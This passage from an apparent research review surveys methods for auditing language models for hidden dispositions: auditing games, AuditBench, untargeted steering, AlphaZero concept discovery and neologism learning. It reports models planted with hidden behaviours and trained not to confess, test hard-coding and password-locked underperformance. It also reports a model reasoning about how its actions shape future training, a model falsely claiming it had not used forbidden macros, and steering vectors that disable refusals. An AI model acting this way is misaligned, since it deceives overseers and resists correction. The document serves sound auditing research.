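A persona vector for sycophancy would miss a habit such as adding needless decimal places if the model did it equally in flattering and candid answers. A search for sycophancy might still catch part of the disposition, since real reward models tend to favour agreeable answers. But an auditor who found that part could easily conclude that the model was sycophantic and stop looking. Searching for the habits one at a time wouldn't help much either, because the ones involving chocolate, decimals and medical advice share only the reason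 behind them.

### How auditors found the objective

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger set of tests, reports that three of the four human teams detected the objective. Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. Researchers have therefore repeated it with AI agents, which can start each run with no memory of earlier ones.

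Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the auditing game 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The two most important tools were interpretability and a search engine for the training data.

The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary described earlier. In one run, an agent used it, apparently by browsing the latents, and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by talking to the model. But it found only one habit this way, and still had to work out the objective behind it.

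The dictionary also had an advantage that an auditor might not have in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the earlier agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on ordinary text. They worry that the dictionary may have been a complicated form of "semantic search", retrieving by meaning the documents that described the objective. If so, the success doesn't show that a dictionary can reveal an objective that no document describes.

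Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a new agent, chosen because it did not know about the original game. When it could search only the pretraining data, it often searched for words it already suspected, such as "reward model", and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. When it could also search the post-training data, it did worse, because it expected the problem to be there and mostly looked there instead of in the pretraining data.

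They also gave agents a dictionary trained only on generic text, which did not reliably help. Agents found latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

The replication had a more promising result with a generic dictionary. Sheshadri and colleagues summed each latent's activity at the token that opens the assistant's turn, across prompts from the training data, and inspected the 20 most active latents. One was active when the model added unnecessary decimals, recommended films, encouraged people to vote or put a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the invented documents, so the model seems to have linked these habits to the documents' descriptions of reward models.

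Sheshadri and colleagues found this latent without using a keyword, but they already knew what the model had learned. In the original Llama model, the latent activates mainly on technical text, including chemical terms, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who saw a label based on that text would have had little reason to connect the latent with chocolate. The researchers are unsure whether the latent would have helped an auditing team.

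Agents did better with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, and could identify the objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show an odd habit, then read explanations of the model's activations that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The explanations helped agents see what the habits had in common, but didn't help them find many more habits.

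This is good evidence that a search can find a describable disposition without a trait word. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the autoencoder from a copy of the target model, which had been trained on the documents, and the explanations sometimes named the Oxford study. The model had therefore learned an English description of its own disposition. A disposition that came from reinforcement learning alone might have no such description for the autoencoder to use. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

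### Fourteen planted behaviours

*AuditBench* tests whether such results hold for other dispositions. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. A few of these behaviours have ordinary names, such as flattery, but most need a description. One model becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

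Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it and by training on conversations that demonstrated it. They then taught the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

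All the agents could chat with the model. The table shows how often they succeeded with chat alone and with each of five additions.

| Additional tool | What people supplied in advance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No specific suspicion | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 106 scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | A contrast between honest and deceptive answers | 22.3% |
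| Batches of answers with the opening words supplied | No specific suspicion | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages that the model writes as the user | No specific suspicion | 53.2% |
| Batches of continuations of plain text | No specific suspicion | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, with or without a hint from the agent. These tools did much better than the two that began with a particular concern, but they also produced far more varied evidence, which may explain much of the difference.

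The automated test conversations show how a list directs a search. They came from Petri, an auditing tool that expands short scenarios into conversations. Its standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, compared with 17 without them. But they identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries asked the model fewer questions of their own and often tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that other agents almost never raised.

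Steering toward honesty had a similar problem. The steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agents followed these leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried persona vectors, for characters such as a pirate and a cartoonish villain, but dropped them because they did worse than other vectors in early tests. None of these characters matched a planted behaviour, so these tests don't show how well a persona vector works when a researcher guesses the right trait.

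The dictionary required no guess, but it helped little overall. It did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. When the researchers had planted this scepticism with documents and used the milder training against confession, agents found it in 1 of 16 runs without the dictionary and 8 of 16 with it. The active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Several other tools led agents to find it in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs.

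In other cases, the agent had the evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model had learned to pass programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The dictionary showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about coding. Another model grew peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents still misread it as sycophancy. That familiar trait word was close enough to the evidence to seem right, so they missed the correct description.

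The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Having the model continue plain text led to success in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained with documents, but it helped much less on models trained with conversations. When the conversation-trained models had also received the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The training documents describe the model's behaviour, so a tool that gets the model to produce text can bring out that description. Dispositions that emerge from reinforcement learning are probably more like the ones planted with conversations, so the lower success rates seem a better guide to how often an audit would find them.

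An Anthropic agent that was given a description of the behaviour built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. Another Anthropic agent, which was given no description, brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The two figures measure different things, and a person still had to read many suspicious-looking conversations from the second agent to find the real problems.

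### What a planted test can't measure

In all these tests, the experimenters had to describe a behaviour before they could plant it. In *AuditBench*, one language model produced the training data from the description, and another compared the agent's guesses with it. The tests therefore could not include a disposition that nobody had described, and even a success rate of 100 percent would apply only to dispositions that people can put into words.

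The choice of behaviours also reflects what researchers already worry about. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. This is reassuring about sabotage, but the three models were not trained to hide it, and an auditor would look for sabotage anyway.

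Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a disposition that emerges more diffusely could be harder to detect.

A better test for undescribed dispositions might not use a description at all. Researchers could steer one model with an unlabelled direction and train a second model on the text it produces. They could then ask auditors to predict which of two answers the second model would give, and score those predictions instead of the names auditors give the disposition.

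### Dispositions that nobody planted

Some models in *AuditBench* accidentally acquired a disposition to continue past the end of their answers and write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this when they had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for any unusual behaviour other than the planted one. They traced it to a bug in the data for the stronger training against confession, where about 11 percent of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. Correcting the data reduced the rate in the worst-affected model from 66.3 to 0.6 percent on a small test.

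This discovery came from a scan for anything unexpected, not from a search for a trait word. Such a scan is about as open as a search in words can be. It also produced many false positives, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce any of the other behaviours it flagged.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another unplanted case. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Explanations of the activations suggested that the model was fixated on slight cues that the user's first language was not English. For one prompt, "Russian" appeared in the explanations before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. People noticed the odd answers without any special tool, but the explanations helped reveal the tendency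 behind them.

The most worrying unplanted example comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reading transcripts from standard evaluations of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and noticing that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. For example, it considered that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. The tasks did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to produce such reasoning.

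The researchers call this disposition "update-aware reasoning". It matters because a scheming model could use it to keep training from changing its goals. In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting.

It is hard to think of a trait word that would have led a search to this disposition. A safety researcher would naturally try "deceptive" or "scheming", but GLM-5.3 seemed to be trying to stay as its developers intended. A search for "self-preserving" would probably produce questions about shutdown and survival. "Conscientious" may be the closest ordinary word, since a conscientious person might refuse to tell a small lie for fear of making it a habit. But a persona vector for conscientiousness would come from comparing careful answers with careless ones, and few of those answers would mention training.

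Technical terms come closer than ordinary trait words. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning in which a model tries to work out things such as whether it is being tested and what the test rewards. Højmark and Newman think GLM-5.3's reasoning probably developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. A search for metagaming might have found some of the same transcripts, though a model can think about its present score without considering how training will change later versions. Researchers can now search for update-aware reasoning by name, but the name came only after they had found it.

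The auditors found the disposition by reading the model's own account of its reasoning. This method fails when the model doesn't write its reasoning down. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in its activations that it was thinking about how to mislead a grader, but it wrote nothing about this.

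## Chess concepts, untargeted steering and new words: searching beyond the existing vocabulary

In the audits, researchers could plant only behaviours they had already described. A search for something undescribed needs a different starting point. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues started from the moves a chess program preferred, and used examples to teach grandmasters what they found (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). Other researchers have looked for any vector that greatly changes a language model's activations, or given a model a new word and asked it what the word means.

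### Concepts in AlphaZero that human games lack

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure explores how play might continue. Schut and colleagues wanted to find knowledge that AlphaZero has and people don't.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. A persona-vector search would begin with a named concept, such as king safety, and collect positions with and without it. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. From a given position, the search procedure produces the line of play that AlphaZero considers best, along with others that it considers worse. If z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the best line and z⁻ₜ is the activation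 after t moves of a worse one, the concept vector v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it sets most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a usable version must require a margin.

Suppose the required margin is 1, the network has two activations, and the best line's activations minus the worse line's are (2, 0) after one move and (3, −1) after two. The solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives margins of 1 and 1.5 and puts no weight on the second activation. Real searches have many more constraints because the researchers also compared the best line with worse lines that branch off later. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary.

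To decide where to look for new concepts, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of dimensions in any layer. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than those from the human games, although AlphaZero's board positions themselves spanned fewer. The researchers searched those two layers and kept only vectors with information found in the space of AlphaZero's games but not in the space of human games. This resembles the residual test described earlier, with human games in place of named trait vectors.

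The filter depends on what people have played rather than what they can describe. It would remove an idea that grandmasters regularly use but nobody has named, and it might keep one that people could easily describe but rarely play.

Schut and colleagues then tested whether each concept could be taught. They found example positions for it, showed them to another AI system that did not know the concept, and checked whether that system learned faster how to play similar positions. Examples chosen with a random vector did not help.

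Finally, they tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the surviving concepts. The grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in other examples. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect. A before-and-after comparison also can't fully separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

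In one of the positions, AlphaZero retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, although most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on an exposed king. The researchers describe the concept roughly as whole-board manoeuvres, but warn that such labels oversimplify. They also found that many of the concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles.

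A chess concept is something a player knows rather than a disposition, since a player can know a manoeuvre without tending to use it. Chess also provides an independent test of whether a concept is useful, because better moves win more games. No such score can test whether someone has correctly understood a model's tendency to be evasive. And whatever AlphaZero learns, its objective is still to win, whereas a new disposition could change a language model's objectives.

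Two parts of the method could still carry over. Researchers could collect pairs of answers in which a fine-tuned model strongly prefers one and the original model does not, which would give them a contrast without having to name the difference. And since the grandmasters learned from examples, people may be able to learn to recognise a disposition the same way before anyone can describe or explain it.

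### Steering toward any large change

Ordinary steering begins with a behaviour that somebody wants to produce. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, instead train a vector to change the model's later activations as much as possible, whatever the effect on behaviour. They add a vector θ at an early layer and record the activation zₜ(θ) for each token t at a later layer. In its simplest form, the problem is to

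maximise Σ ‖zₜ(θ) − zₜ(0)‖² such that ‖θ‖ = R

where zₜ(0) is the activation without steering and R is a fixed length. If the length were free, the easiest way to produce a larger change would be to use a longer vector, and very long vectors produce gibberish. Very short ones do nothing noticeable. For most of the prompts that Mack tried, some length in between gave fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer.

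Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the usual answer. To see why, suppose the layers in between multiply anything along one direction by 10 and almost erase everything else. A vector of length 1 along that direction causes a change of 10. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.014 along any given direction, so it causes a change of about 0.14. The training therefore finds directions that the later layers respond to strongly, which Mack takes as a sign that the model uses them.

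Training from different random starting points can produce different vectors. To get more variety, Mack also required each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

In one experiment, Mack trained 32 vectors on a Qwen chat model with 14 billion parameters, using a single request for dangerous instructions. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as a question about a game, either *Minecraft* or *Dungeons & Dragons*. With the *Minecraft* vector, the model also treated unrelated questions this way, and answered one about taming a cat with advice about the game. Another two vectors stopped the model from refusing. When he subtracted one of these, the model refused to explain how to tie shoes.

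In long conversations, one of the two vectors that stopped refusals tended to make the model drift into role-play, while the other tended to make it treat the subject as a simulation or a mathematical exercise. Each can be described as a disposition, but a search for "compliance" would probably have blended the two.

Mack also tested the method on behaviours he had planted in a smaller Qwen model. The model normally solved arithmetic problems step by step, but certain numbers triggered a declaration of love for cheese or a repeated hostile phrase. He trained 100 vectors on one problem that triggered neither behaviour. In the base version of the model, two vectors produced the cheese behaviour and three produced the hostile one. In the chat version, one produced the cheese behaviour and two produced the hostile one.

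However, the search missed a subtler behaviour, in which certain numbers made the model multiply when it should have added. Existing words can easily describe this behaviour, so missing vocabulary doesn't explain the failure. The method may be better at finding behaviours that change the whole character of the text than those that change one step in a calculation.

Some of the other vectors made the model begin the arithmetic and then continue as if it were solving a crime, identifying a fruit or giving directions. Mack compares these outputs to dreams and doubts that they reflect fully coherent personas. They are the least familiar behaviours the search produced, but a short phrase like "mixes the problem with another subject" still describes them.

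### Are the vectors distinct, and are they natural?

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started from one of Mack's vectors and generated hundreds of others, all at right angles to one another, that had much the same effect. This complicates any attempt to count dispositions by counting directions, because a tendency to write code could then count as more than 800 dispositions.

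The opposite mistake is also possible, because one vector can combine several behaviours. Comparing the vectors' effects on the later layers and on the text would give a better count.

A more basic objection is that steering may show what a model can be made to do rather than what it tends to do. In the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, one reader points out that the vectors can push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. A supporter of the method acknowledges in reply that this kind of optimisation can be too powerful. For example, researchers can optimise an input until even an untrained network outputs a chosen fact, which doesn't show that the network knew it. But Mack's training does not aim at any particular behaviour, and it found behaviours that he had planted, which is good evidence that some of the vectors activate something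 already in the model.

It doesn't show that all of them do. Researchers would also need to find the same behaviour without steering to show that a vector activates a disposition. One suggestion from the comments is to look for a realistic prompt that has the same effect as the vector. Another is to whiten the activations before fixing the vector's length, which would discourage changes in directions where activations rarely vary.

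### Later versions of the search

Mack's own follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, replaces the search for one vector at a time with a small network that imitates how steering at an early layer changes a later one. If Δ(θ) is the average change that a steering vector θ causes, the network approximates it as

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αᵢ σ(vᵢ · θ) uᵢ

Each vᵢ is a direction to steer with, each uᵢ is the resulting direction of change in the later layer, αᵢ sets the size of the effect and σ is a fixed function. The original method measured only the size of the change. The new one also records its direction, which makes it easier to see when two vectors do the same thing. It is also much faster, and can learn 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model from a single prompt in about 30 seconds on one high-end chip.

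Mack tested untargeted steering on a mathematics model that researchers had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the best vector raised the model's accuracy from 3 to 23 percent, recovering about a third of the hidden ability. He argues that a sparse autoencoder could easily miss such a direction, because training doesn't reward it for representing something that is never active in its training text.

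*Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* calls searches for steering vectors "often confirmatory" and takes a different approach. It describes 20 fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model, each trained to answer differently from the original while staying confident in the words it generated, a condition meant to prevent gibberish. For each version, the author subtracted the original model's average activations from the version's own to get a vector, then checked whether steering with that vector reproduced the new behaviour.

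Five of the 20 vectors matched their fine-tuned models well. Three could be described simply as empathy, preachiness, and asking follow-up questions. A fourth made the model present itself as an AI more often. The fifth added a third character to conversations, and steering in the opposite direction produced alliterative, poetic text. People don't normally think of an extra character and alliteration as opposites, so a search based on opposing trait words would not have set up this contrast. The author suspects that the vector combines two separate behaviours, but adds that there may be no distinction in the model between a pure concept and a combination.

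One fine-tuned model became rude almost everywhere, but its vector did not reproduce the rudeness. So even a trait with an ordinary name may not correspond to a single direction.

The scoring also relied on words. A language model summarised how each set of answers had changed, and the score measured how similar the summary for the fine-tuned model was to the summary for its vector. A change that neither summary mentioned could not affect the score. Mack's experiments also relied on a person to read the outputs and decide which were interesting. Neither search needed trait names for training, but both could find only dispositions that a reader would notice.

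Untargeted steering has not become a standard tool. One commenter on Mack and Turner's post thinks the core idea is sound but has rarely seen anyone use it.

### Giving a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin words for concepts inside AI systems, as people do for other new things, such as "doomscrolling". A familiar label can make a machine's concept seem more human than it is. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the machine's version its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. The *AuditBench* agents made a similar mistake when they took growing enthusiasm for sycophancy.

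A language model represents each word or part of a word by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it looks up before processing the text. The researchers add an embedding for a new word and train only that embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. Each training example pairs a request containing the new word with two answers, one that shows the intended concept and one that does not.

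They used this to capture a model's own standard for good answers. A Gemma model wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, the model's scores for them averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not "good" in this sense, the model refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The difference in scores is modest, but the method didn't require anyone to define a good answer.

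### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went further and asked the model to explain its new words. They trained words for seven behaviours in a small Gemma model, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model for synonyms of each word and gave it a 12-question questionnaire about the word. A Gemini model condensed the answers into a written instruction.

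A model could easily make up an explanation, so the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the explanation and measured whether the behaviour still appeared. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. The score is

share of gap closed = (x − base) / (training − base)

where x is the result with the explanation, "base" is the model's normal result and "training" is the result for the training examples. For instance, flattery averaged 1.6 out of 10 in normal answers and 8.5 in the training examples. An explanation that produced a score of 5.05 would close half the gap.

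| Behaviour | New word | Written explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the written explanations worked nearly as well as the new words, while single synonyms did much worse. This supports the distinction between unlisted and describable dispositions, since a few sentences can capture a behaviour that no single word does.

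But an explanation can score well without being accurate. The explanation for wrong answers was an instruction for the model to be confused or unhelpful and to reply with a random word or string of characters. Following that instruction would certainly make the answers wrong, which is what the test measured, but the instruction poorly describes the examples, which another model had written to be deliberately incorrect.

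A low score can mislead as well. The explanation for frequent use of "like" closed only 32 percent of the gap, although anyone could describe this behaviour in a few words. If researchers got the same score for an unknown disposition, they might conclude that it could not be put into words, when the model had only explained it badly.

Some of the explanations may also reflect Gemini's input more than the model's understanding of its own word. Gemini was given the questionnaire answers, which sometimes showed the behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that its explanation of the "like" word drew on how often the answers used "like".

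### When "lack" means "short"

The researchers had trained a new word for single-sentence answers. When they asked the model for ten synonyms, one that surprised them was "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of the model's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never learned the new word, where the median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

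Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because people see them as unrelated but they have a similar effect on models. In another case, asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25 percent of the gap for flattery. The effects are real, but the name may overstate how alien they are, since a person asked to write "a lack answer" might well guess that it should leave things out. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so their agreement is weaker evidence about language models in general than agreement between unrelated models would be.

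Some of the odd synonyms may come from the starting point of training. Each new embedding began as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The model may therefore have been describing what remained of the starting word. Repeating the experiment from several starting words would show which synonyms belong to the new concept.

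All seven behaviours had ordinary descriptions from the start. The researchers came closer to a machine's own concept with a word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore capture a property that people can define in a sentence but could not easily recognise.

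### Whether human language is enough

There is a good argument that language models will mostly have dispositions that people can describe. The characters that a model learns from human text should differ in ways that people notice and discuss. The lexical hypothesis suggests that the most important of these differences will have single-word names. Sentences can cover much more, because they combine words to describe things that nobody has named.

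Words can also be combined, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion three-word sequences, more than enough to label the ten billion combinations in the report's first example. But a label helps only people who know what it refers to, and the words' existing meanings may not match the differences between the combinations.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. They argue that people can't think or communicate well without short words, and ask readers to imagine describing a house every time they wanted to mention one. This is a good reason to coin words, but an auditor who needed a whole paragraph to describe a dangerous disposition would still have found it. The disagreement that matters for safety is whether a description short enough to use would let people predict what the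 model will do.

Most results from untargeted steering suggest that existing words would be enough to describe what a search finds. The searches produced empathy, preachiness, refusals and references to games, and even the strangest outputs had short descriptions. The crosscoder studies found much the same. This evidence is limited, because in nearly every case a person or a language model selected the results by describing them.

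AlphaZero gives some support to both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game. They had chosen those concepts in advance, but a method that needed no labels also found several factors that people could interpret. If a network develops human concepts without any human data, one trained on human text should have even more of them. But the concepts Schut and colleagues found were difficult to label, even though people have spent centuries developing a vocabulary for chess.

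AlphaZero learned entirely from winning and losing, so its concepts are better evidence about reinforcement learning than about pretraining. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems surpass people. The gap in chess was small enough for world champions to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples, but most auditors will not have comparable expertise in the tasks a model performs.

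The "lack" result raises a different problem because a model might describe its own disposition in ordinary English words that affect it in ways people don't expect. The description could work perfectly as an instruction to the model and still mislead a human reader. Plug-in evaluation would not detect this, because it tests only how a model responds to the words.

Researchers could test whether people understand the effect of an unlabelled vector by steering a model with it and asking two groups to predict how the model would respond to new prompts. One group would first read the best available description of the change, and the other would study examples of the steered model's answers. If the group that saw examples did consistently better, the description would be missing something that people can learn. If neither group beat chance on a behaviour that other tests had shown to be consistent,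 then even examples would not be enough for people to predict it.
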